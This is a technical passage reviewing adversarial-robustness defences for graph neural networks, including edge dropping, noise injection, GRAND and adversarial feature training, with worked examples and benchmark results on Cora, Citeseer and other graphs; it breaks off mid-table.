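Wu and colleagues argue that, against attackers who add links, Dai and colleagues' defence works only when it happens to drop edges between dissimilar nodes. Their own defence, Jaccard-GCN, removes such edges on purpose. When they deleted every edge between nodes with zero similarity before training, accuracy on 40 Cora-ML nodes attacked by Nettack rose from 2.5% to 60%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.7%. The 60% is optimistic because none of the attacks in that test tried to evade the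 filter, but the improvement is still much larger than the one-point gain from random dropping.

### Four genuine neighbours and two inserted ones

If an attacker adds two edges to a node with four genuine neighbours, inserted edges make up one third of its links. Dropping each edge independently with probability 0.5 removes both inserted edges with probability $0.5^2=0.25$. But each genuine edge is equally likely to be dropped, so the expected inserted share among the surviving neighbours is still one third.

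The six edges have $2^6=64$ equally likely outcomes:

| Inserted share among surviving neighbours | Outcomes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | 25 | 39% |
| Exactly one third | 13 | 20% |
| Above one third | 25 | 39% |
| No neighbours left | 1 | 2% |

Dropping edges lowers the share of inserted neighbours exactly as often as it raises it. In seven of the 64 outcomes, the inserted neighbours outnumber the genuine ones, which never happens on the full graph. Changing the drop rate $p$ doesn't help, because the expected share stays at one third for every $p$ below 1.

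This calculation applies to poisoning, where the inserted edges are already in the training graph. DropEdge then varies the mix of genuine and inserted edges during training, which may stop the model from relying on any particular inserted edge. Under evasion, the training graph contains only the four genuine edges. The model trains with some of them missing, but at test time the node has all four plus two inserted edges. DropEdge cannot produce this neighbourhood because it only removes edges. Any protection must therefore be indirect, for instance if the model learns to give more weight to the node's own features.

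Some schemes also drop edges at test time and combine the predictions from many random draws. These schemes can offer guarantees if they follow a precise procedure, which a later section explains.

### Variants that choose what to drop or add

If the problem is that random dropping treats genuine and inserted edges alike, the obvious fix is to drop inserted edges more often. Suppose the program in the six-neighbour example kept each genuine edge with probability 0.5 but each inserted edge with probability 0.1. The program would then drop both inserted edges in 81% of draws.

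DropCONN, the method of Chen, Li and Wu, tries to do this without knowing which edges are inserted. It keeps the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{d_i\,d_j}{d_i+d_j}\,S_{ij},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ and $S_{ij}$ is the Jaccard similarity. Edges between well-connected, similar nodes therefore survive most often, and an edge with zero similarity never does. Training draws a separate thinned graph for each layer. At test time, DropCONN draws many thinned graphs and averages the predictions.

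Chen, Li and Wu tested DropCONN on Cora and Citeseer against poisoning by Nettack, random insertions, and Metattack, which alters edges to lower accuracy over the whole graph. On Cora, five Nettack changes per target cut a plain GCN's accuracy from 81.5% to 40.8%. DropCONN beat the GCN by 1.9 to 6.9 points across the numbers of changes tested, and beat the best of three other methods, including DropEdge at a rate of 0.5, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. So with five changes, DropCONN classified at most 47.7% of the papers correctly and DropEdge at most 46.8%. Both improve on the GCN, but the attack still succeeds on a large share of the nodes. On clean data, DropCONN lowered accuracy by one point on Cora and half a point on Citeseer.

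Much of DropCONN's advantage comes from the similarity term, since removing it lowered the score by an average of 2.7 points on Cora and 2.2 on Citeseer. This makes it hard to accept the claim that DropCONN uses no information about the attack methods. Its designers chose the term because earlier attacks link dissimilar nodes, so the objection about prior knowledge applies to DropCONN as well as to Jaccard-GCN.

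The rule can fail on the four-paper graph. The harmful edge between papers 1 and 4 has similarity 1/2, because both contain "theorem". The genuine edge between papers 1 and 2 has the same similarity, and the one between papers 2 and 4 has zero. DropCONN would therefore often keep the attacker's edge and always discard the real citation between papers 2 and 4. The example's two-word dictionary exaggerates the problem, but an attacker who knows the rule can still look for similar nodes of another class.

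ADEdgeDrop replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. It builds a line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and trains a second GNN on it to score the edges. During training, it removes edges that score below a threshold, but testing uses the full graph. The second GNN's training labels mark an edge as worth keeping if its endpoints have similar enough features, so this method also relies on homophily.

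The method's inner search adds bounded noise to the edge scores to raise the edge scorer's loss. It does not look for the edges whose removal would most harm the node classifier, so despite the word "adversarial" in its name, the method isn't adversarial training of the classifier in the strict sense.

ADEdgeDrop is better than random selection at finding dispensable edges. When Chen, Wu and colleagues permanently removed 57% of Pubmed's edges and trained a plain GCN on the rest, accuracy was 74.8% with ADEdgeDrop choosing the edges to remove and 72.2% with random removal, compared with 77.1% with all edges. However, the tests they call attacks are the random additions and removals mentioned above. No edge is chosen because it hurts the model, so the tests measure resistance to random corruption rather than to an attacker.

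RADE is the only variant that also adds edges. In each epoch it deletes existing edges with probability $p$ and inserts missing ones with probability $q$. It also corrects the mismatch between training and testing. With deletions alone, RADE would multiply the message from paper 2 to paper 1 in the four-paper graph by $0.354/0.209\approx 1.69$ during training, which restores the message's average contribution to its full-graph value. One version of RADE, aimed only at over-fitting, shifts messages over added edges so that they cancel out on average. A second version keeps their average effect at test time to help information travel between distant nodes.

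RADE inserts edges as well as deleting them, which seems to make it a better match for real attacks, but its value as a defence is unknown until someone tests it against them. It starts with a deletion probability of $p=0.5$ and an insertion probability $q$ equal to the share of all node pairs that are linked. On Cora that means deleting about 2,700 edges and adding about 5,400, or four new neighbours per node, and most of the added edges join papers from different classes. Saber and Salehi-Abari report that RADE's first variant reached 81.1% on Cora, against 80.1% for a plain GCN, 80.4% when it only dropped edges and 80.7% when it only added them. These accuracies are on clean graphs and may not carry over to attacked ones, because RADE's correction cancels the average effect of added edges, whereas an attacker's additions all push predictions in the same direction.

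| Method | Changes during training | Graph at test time | Evidence on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' edge dropping | Random deletions | Full | Attacks that delete one edge |
| DropCONN | Deletions biased by degree and similarity | Many thinned graphs, averaged | Nettack, Metattack and random insertions |
| ADEdgeDrop | Deletions chosen by a second GNN | Full | Random insertions and deletions only |
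| RADE | Random deletions and insertions | Full, with an added correction in one variant | None: accuracy on clean graphs |

### Choosing the dropping rate

No single value of $p$ works everywhere. A rate of 0.5 is a common starting point, but its effect depends on how many neighbours nodes have. A node with $d$ neighbours loses all of them with probability $p^d$:

| Rate $p$ | One neighbour | Two neighbours | Five neighbours |
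|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 17% |

The middle column also gives the chance that both inserted edges are dropped in the six-neighbour example. A drop rate high enough to often remove both inserted edges from an attacked node will therefore isolate ordinary nodes with two neighbours just as often.

A reasonable search tries rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with several random seeds each. The model with $p=0$ should get the same tuning effort as the others, since Lee and colleagues' results suggest that weak baselines account for part of the reported gains. Each rate needs two measurements of accuracy on the validation nodes, one on the clean graph and one under an attack that may insert edges. The best choice is the rate with the highest accuracy under attack among those that keep the loss of clean accuracy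 within a limit set beforehand. If its lead over $p=0$ is smaller than the spread between seeds, it is better to leave DropEdge out.

RADE avoids the search for good rates by adjusting them during training, so that the random changes and the ordinary loss have similar-sized effects on the weights. This beat fixed, tuned rates on all eight of its node-classification datasets, mostly by small margins. However, the method is designed for accuracy on unattacked graphs, and there is no reason to expect it to find the most robust rate.

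Several signs point to a bad choice:

- **Accuracy falls on nodes with few neighbours.** The rate is probably too high. On Squirrel, DropEdge took the third of nodes with the lowest degrees from 45.9% to 43.2% in Lee and colleagues' tests.
- **The model does better on thinned graphs than on the full one.** It has adapted to the training weights, and a lower rate or a correction like RADE's may help.
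- **Accuracy approaches that of a model without edges.** In Lee and colleagues' tests on Cora, such a model scored 65% and a GCN 83%. A GNN that has stopped using its edges will look robust to edge attacks.
- **Accuracy is worst at the smallest nonzero rates and improves as the rate rises.** The program may be reading the rate as the share of edges to keep, which is how the ADEdgeDrop paper writes its formula for random dropping.
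- **Accuracy improves under deletions but not under insertions.** Raising the rate won't fix this, because the training graphs still contain no inserted edges. Training on optimised edge changes can include them.

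## Training with random feature noise

DropEdge only removes edges, so it cannot simulate an attack that adds them. Training with feature noise leaves the edges unchanged and adds small random noise to the feature values passed along them. The hope is that a model trained this way will also tolerate the disturbance caused by a neighbour added by an attacker.

### Where and when to add noise

Training can add noise to the input features $X$ or to a hidden representation, the rows of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Hidden representations are continuous even when the inputs are binary word indicators, so small noise makes sense there on any dataset.

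Where the noise is added also matters, because a GCN averages some of it away. Suppose every node's features receive independent noise with standard deviation $s$. For a node with 15 neighbours, all of the same degree as the node, the GCN averages 16 noisy rows, which reduces the noise to $s/4$. For a node with one neighbour of the same degree, the noise falls only to $0.71s$. Noise added after the last averaging step is not reduced.

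The other choice is whether to add noise only in training or also at inference, when the finished model makes predictions. Noise used only in training affects later predictions only through the learned weights. With noise at inference, the same node can receive different classes on two runs. *GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) explains that the reason for adding noise at both stages in image recognition is that it might cancel the attacker's pattern. It also reports that adversarial training generally worked slightly better than noise on images, and that methods carried over directly from images improved GCNs only marginally.

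### Noise in the hidden layers

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, proposed NoisyGNN, which uses noise both in training and at inference. For a network with layers $\Phi^1,\dots,\Phi^\ell$ and noise after layer $i$, the model is

$$f = \Phi^{\ell}\circ\cdots\circ\Phi^{i+1}\big(\Phi^{i}\circ\cdots\circ\Phi^{1}(A,X) + T\big).$$

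$T$ is a matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\beta$. This $\beta$ is the noise scale, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\beta}$. (A program that multiplies standard normal numbers by $\beta$ produces variance $\beta^2$ instead.) The procedure is short:

1. Run the graph through the first $i$ layers.
2. Draw a fresh $T$ and add it to the result.
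3. Run the remaining layers, compute the loss and update the weights.
4. Repeat until training ends.
5. At inference, draw a new $T$ and add it in the same place.

Ennadir and colleagues add noise only at selected layers, because earlier work found that noise at every layer can ruin accuracy on new data. Their test models had two graph layers with 16 hidden units, followed by a small network that processes each node separately.

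### What the bounds promise

The bounds limit how far an attack can move the model's random output. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For two graph layers and an attack of size at most $\epsilon$, the divergence is at most:

| Model | Edge attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | $\dfrac{2(\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\|X\|\epsilon)^2}{\beta}$ | $\dfrac{(\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\epsilon)^2}{2\beta}$ |
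| GIN | $\dfrac{\big(\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\|X\|\epsilon(2\|A\|+\epsilon)\big)^2}{2\beta}$ | $\dfrac{(\|A\|\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\epsilon)^2}{2\beta}$ |

GIN, the graph isomorphism network, adds up neighbours' rows instead of averaging them. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two layers' weights, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Doubling $\beta$ halves every bound. Smaller weight norms also lower the bounds. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, by one of the same researchers, describes a later method that limits these norms by training the weight matrices to be close to orthonormal, since an orthonormal matrix has norm 1.

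A small bound means that the outputs before and after the attack are hard to tell apart, but both can still be wrong. For example, a model that outputs almost pure noise is useless even though its bound is very small.

The bounds can also be very loose. In the four-paper graph with two layers and $W_1=W_2=I$, adding edge 1–4 changes $\hat{A}$ by 0.5. The norm of $X$ is 1.90, so the bound is $1.81/\beta$. (The example uses the change in $\hat{A}$, as the proof does, although $\epsilon$ is defined by changes in $A$.) By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any class then changes by at most $0.95/\sqrt{\beta}$. Guaranteeing a change below 0.1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 9.5, although every noiseless score is below 1. The actual divergence for paper 1 is $0.0105/\beta$, about 170 times smaller than the bound.

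The proof treats the noise as if it entered after the second graph layer. If it enters after the first, the bound can fail. For example, multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 leaves the noiseless predictions and the bound unchanged, but shrinks the noise reaching the output to a tenth of its size. Training can move the weights in this direction by itself, so fixing $\beta$ does not guarantee that the effective noise stays fixed.

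Ennadir and colleagues define robustness as an average over all altered graphs within the budget, and wrongly state that this implies worst-case robustness. In the four-paper graph, the worst single edge change raised the loss far more than the average one did. The error does not affect the bounds, because their derivation covers each altered graph separately.

They also take the tighter GCN bound as a sign that GCNs are more robust than GINs to edge changes. In their own tests with two gradient-based attacks, however, the noisy GIN beat the noisy GCN in 13 of 16 comparisons, so the ranking of the bounds is a poor guide to which model to use.

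### How noise injection performed

The 2024 tests changed 5% or 10% of edges with Metattack, PGD or DICE, a simple attack that removes links within classes and adds links between them. The datasets were the usual citation networks and Polblogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs in two classes with no node features. The method was compared with Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, which prunes suspicious edges, and RGCN, which represents nodes by normal distributions. The table shows accuracy in percent for the GCN versions, with 10% of edges changed in the attacked columns.

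| Dataset | Noise, no attack | Noise, Metattack | Best competitor, Metattack | Noise, PGD | Best competitor, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.2 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 72.4 |
| Citeseer | 71.9 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 61.3 |
| Pubmed | 85.0 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| Polblogs | 95.2 | 73.4 | 84.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |

Noise injection came first in three of the eight comparisons on attacked graphs, leading by about half a point on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs under DICE. It fell well behind in other comparisons on Pubmed and Polblogs.

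The main results leave out an undefended GCN, so they don't show how much the noise contributed. Adding noise to GNNGuard and the Jaccard filter gives a better indication. With 25% of edges changed, the noise improved accuracy in 27 of 30 comparisons, and the average gain over all 30 was 1.4 points.

Ennadir and colleagues tested feature attacks on a reduced version of OGB-arXiv with 31,971 nodes. The noisy GCN scored 66.9% on clean data, 64.3% after the strongest random feature noise and 64.9% after a PGD attack. In both attacked cases, it beat three other defences by 1.3 points. But PGD did less damage than the strongest random noise to all four models, so these results are weak evidence of how well the noisy GCN would resist a capable attacker.

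Training with noise took 1.29 seconds on Cora and 2.41 on Pubmed, compared with 28.5 and 731 seconds for GNNGuard. The added computation grows with the size of the graph because $T$ has one row per node, although Ennadir and colleagues write that it doesn't. Drawing random numbers still takes little time compared with the rest of a layer's computation.

A 2026 test supplies the missing comparison with a plain GCN. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) includes a model labelled NoiseG, apparently NoisyGNN, in its results on Polblogs:

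| Attack | Plain GCN | With noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 95.9% | +0.2 |
| Random changes | 81.3% | 83.8% | +2.5 |
| Nettack | 92.6% | 94.3% | +1.7 |
| DICE | 71.5% | 73.8% | +2.3 |
| MinMax | 70.1% | 63.0% | −7.2 |
| Metattack | 63.1% | 62.6% | −0.5 |

Noise helped a little against random changes, Nettack and DICE, but not against Metattack and the gradient-based MinMax, which are both designed to account for the model being retrained. The paper's proposed edge-removal method kept 94.2% under MinMax and 82.7% under Metattack. These figures cover one graph without features, but they match the modest gains of 2024.

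### GRAND: hiding whole nodes

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, put the noise at the input and use it only in training. Their method, GRAND, hides the features of randomly chosen nodes, an operation they call DropNode. In each epoch it does the following:

1. For each node, replace the whole feature row with zeros with probability $\delta$, and multiply the surviving rows by $1/(1-\delta)$ so that the average stays the same. Call the result $\tilde{X}$.
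2. Spread the features over the graph for up to $K$ steps and average: $\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat{A}^k\tilde{X}$.
3. Repeat both steps to get $S$ different copies, and run each through an ordinary neural network that sees one node at a time.
4. Update the weights using the loss $L_{\text{sup}}+\lambda L_{\text{con}}$.

$L_{\text{sup}}$ is the usual loss on the labelled nodes, averaged over the copies. For the consistency loss $L_{\text{con}}$, GRAND averages each node's predictions over the $S$ copies, sharpens this average so that likely classes become likelier, and penalises the squared distance between each copy's prediction and the sharpened average. This loss needs no labels, so it covers every node in the graph. At inference GRAND uses the original features.

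On the four-paper graph with $K=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, paper 1's features after spreading depend on which of papers 1 and 2 survive:

| Papers kept | Features of paper 1 after spreading |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1.854, 1.500) |
| Only 1 | (1.500, 1.500) |
| Only 2 | (0.354, 0.000) |
| Neither | (0.000, 0.000) |

The four cases are equally likely, and their average is (0.927, 0.750), the same as the value without noise. The consistency loss trains the network to predict similar classes in all four, which discourages it from relying on any one paper.

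Feng and colleagues make this precise for a simplified model with two classes and a single layer. The consistency loss then adds up approximately this penalty over all nodes $i$:

$$z_i^2(1-z_i)^2\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j \bar{A}_{ij}^2\,(X_j W)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the predicted probability of one class and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the weight of node $j$ in node $i$'s features. The penalty is large when the prediction for node $i$ is uncertain and some node $j$ strongly influences it. An inserted neighbour has this kind of influence, so there is reason to expect some protection. But DropNode never trains the model on neighbourhoods with false content added. Feng and colleagues also warn that the method may fail on graphs where linked nodes differ, because it relies on neighbours to make up for the hidden features.

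On the clean Cora graph, GRAND reached 85.4% accuracy, against 81.5% for a GCN. Without DropNode and the consistency loss, GRAND scored 83.2%, so these two account for 2.2 of the 3.9 points. When Feng and colleagues added 10% random edges to Cora, accuracy fell by 7% for GRAND and 12% for a GCN. GRAND also beat the GCN under Metattack. These robustness tests don't separate the effect of DropNode from that of the architecture. A successor, *GRAND+* (2022), approximates the spreading step so the method can train on large graphs in small batches.

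### The cost of noise at inference

Unlike GRAND, NoisyGNN also adds noise whenever it makes a prediction, which can reduce its accuracy. The effect is easiest to see in the classification margin, which Ngo and colleagues define as the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so a prediction is correct when the margin is positive.

Suppose a node has margin $m=1$ and inference noise adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s=1$ to the margin. (With two classes and independent noise on both final scores, this corresponds to $\beta=0.5$.) If an attack lowers the margin by $a$, one noisy prediction is wrong with probability

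$$P(\text{wrong}) = F\!\left(\frac{a-m}{s}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Without an attack this is $F(-1)\approx 16\%$. An attack with $a=1.2$ lowers the margin to $-0.2$. The noiseless model is then always wrong, while the noisy one is wrong with probability $F(0.2)\approx 58\%$.

| Noise $s$ | No attack | $a=0.5$ | $a=1.2$ | $a=3$ |
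|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% | 66% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 58% | 98% |
| 2 | 31% | 40% | 54% | 84% |

Noise at inference reduces errors only on nodes where the attack would have succeeded without it, and the error rate on those nodes stays above 50%. It adds errors on all other nodes. If all nodes had a margin of 1 and all attacks had $a=1.2$, noise with $s=1$ would reduce the total number of errors only if attackers reached more than 27% of the nodes.

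Averaging many noisy predictions doesn't correct the prediction for the attacked node in this example, because the average margin is still $-0.2$. Drawing new noise for every request also gives a fraudster who can submit the same unaltered transaction four times about a 50% chance of at least one wrong prediction.

The example holds the model fixed, but training with noise can change it. Nodes with small margins are often misclassified during noisy training, which pushes the model toward wider margins. If the margin in the example grew from 1 to 1.5, the attack with $a=1.2$ would fail even with the noise switched off. A defender should test the trained model with and without noise at inference to separate this benefit from the effect of the randomness.

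### Choosing the noise scale

Choosing the $\beta$ with the best clean validation accuracy usually leads to little or no noise, since the cost shows on clean data and the benefit does not. A noise-based defence may therefore enter a benchmark tuned on clean data, like that of Ngo and colleagues, with its noise almost off. A defender who has not seen the attack can instead decide how much clean accuracy to give up:

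1. Fix the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy, for example one percentage point.
2. Train models with $\beta=0$ and with a range of larger values, using several random seeds for each.
3. Measure clean validation accuracy over many noise draws, with the noise on at inference if the final model will use it.
4. Keep the largest $\beta$ that stays within the limit.
5. Fix this choice before running any attack.

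Recording the size of the noise relative to the hidden values also helps, because the same $\beta$ can have almost no effect once the weights grow. The procedure only finds how much noise the defender can tolerate. The attacks in the final test are needed to determine whether that noise gives enough protection to justify its use.

If a defender tunes $\beta$ on attacked data, the best value depends on the attack's type of change, its budget and the algorithm that searched for it. In the margin table, a defender who tunes on attacks with $a=0.5$ would choose no noise, while one who tunes on $a=1.2$ would choose as much as possible. Tuning this way is reasonable if the defender knows which attack to expect, but the result is then not evidence of robustness to unknown attacks. Ennadir and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on validation data and don't say whether the graph had been attacked. Feng and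 colleagues tuned GRAND's number of steps $K$ separately for each attack strength under Metattack, which a defender could do only if they knew the strength.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Emergent Robustness Degradation While Scaling Graph Learning*, tried to avoid choosing a single noise scale. On Cora, they found that models with more noise kept steadier accuracy as attacks grew stronger but were less accurate on the clean graph. Their model, DRAGON, therefore contains several versions of each layer with different amounts of noise, and a small gating network picks versions for each node. On Cora, it uses ten versions, with scale factors from 0.3 to 3.0.

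Yuan and colleagues tested against attacks that inject new nodes. Adding only the multi-scale noise to a standard GNN raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 24.9% to 47.7% on Flickr, a graph of images, but only from 23.8% to 26.5% on AMiner, a citation network. They attribute the weak result on AMiner to its small number of features. The Flickr gain is far larger than any NoisyGNN achieved, but the attacker optimised the injected nodes against a plain GCN, not the noisy model. The design also still relied on some prior knowledge of the attack, because they chose the number of versions by accuracy under a weak form of the attack used in their main tests.

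## Training with worst-case feature noise

Training with random feature noise rarely includes the change that would mislead the model most. Adversarial training searches for that change at every step and trains on it. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning*, write its objective with separate changes to edges and features, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_X$. Feature-based methods fix $\Delta_A$ at zero. This makes the search easier because features can change by any small amount, while an edge is either present or absent. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) still divides the field into feature-based, edge-based and combined methods, and applies adversarial training to a newer task, fine-tuning pre-trained GNNs.

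### The gradient search

The usual search is PGD, which climbs the loss here despite the "descent" in its name. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, give the version that limits each entry of the noise matrix $\delta$ to at most $\epsilon$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta; A, X+\delta_t))\big).$$

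Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which brings the noise back within the budget. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a small random $\delta$ of the same shape as $X$.
2. Run the model on $X+\delta$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Add $\alpha$ to the entries of $\delta$ with a positive gradient and subtract $\alpha$ from those with a negative one.
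4. Set any entry above $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and any entry below $-\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$. (If the budget limits the total size of the noise, scale the whole matrix down instead.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken $M$ steps.
6. Hold $\delta$ fixed, compute the loss on $X+\delta$ and update the weights to lower it.

In the four-paper graph, suppose again that paper 1 is the only labelled node and its class is N. Its margin, the N score minus the T score, starts at 0.354. The gradient favours less "neuron" and more "theorem" in papers 1 and 2. Papers 3 and 4 have no influence on paper 1 in a single layer, so their gradients are zero. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and, for simplicity, a start from zero noise, the search goes like this:

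| Step | Features of paper 1 | Features of paper 2 | Margin of paper 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.354 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.183 |
| 2 | (0.8, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.012 |
| 3, before projection | (0.7, 1.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.159 |
| 3, after projection | (0.8, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.012 |

The third step would flip the prediction, but the projection undoes the flip. A slightly larger budget of $\epsilon=0.21$ would have been enough.

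The search raises the loss from 0.532 to 0.687. Moving each entry up or down by 0.2 at random would raise it to only 0.536 on average. The same comparison is a useful check on a real program. If the search raises the loss barely more than random noise of the same size does, the step size is probably wrong or the code has a bug. Training is then effectively random perturbation training, but takes several times as much computation.

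Choosing $\epsilon$ is difficult. Kong and colleagues point out that image researchers have a customary limit of 8/255, below which people hardly notice a change, but that node features have no such limit.

### FLAG reuses the gradients

Kong and colleagues built FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs) to raise accuracy on clean graphs rather than to resist attacks, and they tested it on unattacked data.

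FLAG saves computation because the backward pass that gives the gradient for the noise can also give the gradient for the weights, at almost no extra cost. PGD uses the weight gradient only once, after the search ends. FLAG keeps the one from every pass and applies their average:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L(\theta; A, X+\delta_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate. An earlier method for images, called "free" adversarial training, updated the weights after every pass. Each noise matrix then trained a model slightly different from the one it was meant to mislead. FLAG leaves the weights alone until all $M$ passes are done.

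Because of the averaging, FLAG trains on noise of increasing size, up to $\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and so on per entry, whereas PGD trains only on the final, strongest noise. The first matrix, $\delta_1$, is purely random, so with the $M=3$ that Kong and colleagues use throughout, a third of each weight update comes from training on random noise. FLAG also skips the projection, so the only limit on an entry is $M\alpha$. In node classification, it can take larger steps for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones, which helped most where labels were scarce.

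On a large graph of products, FLAG raised the accuracy of GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 79.5% to 81.8%. PGD with eight steps reached 81.0% and the "free" method 79.4%. With fewer epochs, FLAG reached 80.6% in 91 minutes of training, compared with 88 minutes for the ordinary model. On OGB-arXiv the gains were at most 0.7 points. On a protein graph without node features, where the researchers built features from the edges, two of three models got worse.

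Training with worst-case noise usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but it can raise accuracy on clean graph data. Kong and colleagues conjecture that the reason is the discrete features, not the graph, though they say they have no theory to justify this. FLAG also improved ordinary neural networks that ignore edges, raising accuracy from 61.1% to 62.4% on the product graph. On Cora, one-step adversarial noise helped a GCN while the features were binary, but began to hurt once the researchers added enough Gaussian noise to them.

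Yang and colleagues added FLAG to a GCN in 2025 and tested it on seven datasets. Accuracy rose on four, by at most 1.9 points, and fell on two, by 0.6 points on Squirrel and 1.2 on Citeseer. On the seventh, FLAG ran out of memory.

### Penalising disagreement between linked nodes

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, wanted both better accuracy and more resistance to feature changes. Their method, GraphAT, looks for noise that makes a node's prediction disagree with its neighbours' predictions. For node $i$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$, the noise is

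$$r_i = \arg\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} D\big(f(x_i+r),\ f(x_j)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, for instance by the KL divergence. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus $\beta$ times the same sum over all nodes, with the noise in place. GraphAT doesn't solve the maximisation exactly. It computes the gradient $g_i$ once and takes a single step to the edge of the budget, $r_i \approx \epsilon\,g_i/\|g_i\|$, so the extra cost is about one forward and one backward pass. It also samples a few neighbours per node, and one or two were enough.

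The search needs no labels, so it covers every node, but it does not maximise the classification error. In the four-paper graph, the penalty pushes the predictions for papers 2 and 4 together because they are linked, even though they belong to different classes.

GraphAT raised a GCN's clean accuracy from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora and from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer. A version that also penalises changes in each node's own prediction reached 82.6% and 73.7%. This second penalty needs a random starting point, because the distance between the clean and noisy predictions has zero gradient at zero noise. The benefit was largest for nodes with one or two neighbours.

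There is little evidence on how well GraphAT resists attacks. Noise with $\epsilon=0.01$ lowered the plain GCN's accuracy by a relative 6.6% on Cora and 21.1% on Citeseer, compared with 1.6% and 4.1% for GraphAT. However, the test generated this noise with GraphAT's own rule, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who maximises the classification loss.

The penalty can sharply reduce accuracy on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes usually differ in class. Yang and colleagues include a baseline labelled VAT, which appears to be GraphAT. It improved a GCN's accuracy by 1.1 points on Cora and 1.5 points on Citeseer, but cut it from 50.7% to 27.9% on Squirrel, a heterophilic graph.

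### Worst-case noise in a hidden layer

Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, aimed mainly at resistance, including resistance to edge attacks, while keeping or improving clean accuracy. A search over edges was too slow to repeat in every training step. The output of the first GCN layer, $H^{(1)}$, already depends on both the features and the edges, so they perturbed that instead. Their method, LAT-GCN, adds $\lambda R$ to the loss, where

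$$R = \max_{\|\zeta_i\|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every node } i}\ \|\hat{A}\,\zeta\,W_2\|_F^2.$$

The matrix $\zeta$ is the noise in the hidden layer, $W_2$ holds the second layer's weights, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. $R$ is the largest total squared change that the noise can cause in the final scores. An optimiser searches for $\zeta$ before each weight update. Since $R$ grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, only the product $\lambda\epsilon^2$ matters, so Jin and Zhang fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 and tuned only $\epsilon$. An epoch on Cora took 0.7 seconds instead of 0.3.

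Clean accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3% on Cora and from 70.9% to 72.1% on Citeseer, but fell from 79.0% to 78.8% on Pubmed. Nettack then attacked 100 Cora nodes one at a time, with one to ten changes allowed, and succeeded clearly less often than against a plain GCN. This test is better than GraphAT's because the attack differs from the training noise. But Nettack chooses its changes using a simplified GCN and doesn't account for the defence.

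Perturbing the hidden layer only approximates changing the edges, because a forged link changes $\hat{A}$ in both layers, while the penalty keeps the second $\hat{A}$ at its clean value. Training can also lower the penalty without making the model more robust, by rescaling the weights between layers in the same way that weakens NoisyGNN's noise. A tenfold rescaling cuts $R$ to a hundredth of its value. Weight decay limits this effect, and setting $\epsilon$ relative to the size of the hidden values would remove it.

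### Random against adversarial perturbation in 2025

Worst-case noise takes much more computation than random noise, so it should perform better to justify its use. Yang and colleagues compared the two in 2025 with three kinds of GNN on seven datasets, giving 21 settings. They perturbed the features, edges, weights or hidden representations (which they call embeddings), each once at random and once adversarially.

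The table shows a GCN's clean accuracy on two of the datasets and the average gain over unperturbed training across all 21 settings. Trained without perturbation, the GCN scored 87.3% on Cora and 50.7% on Squirrel.

| What training perturbs | Cora: random / adversarial | Squirrel: random / adversarial | Average gain in points: random / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
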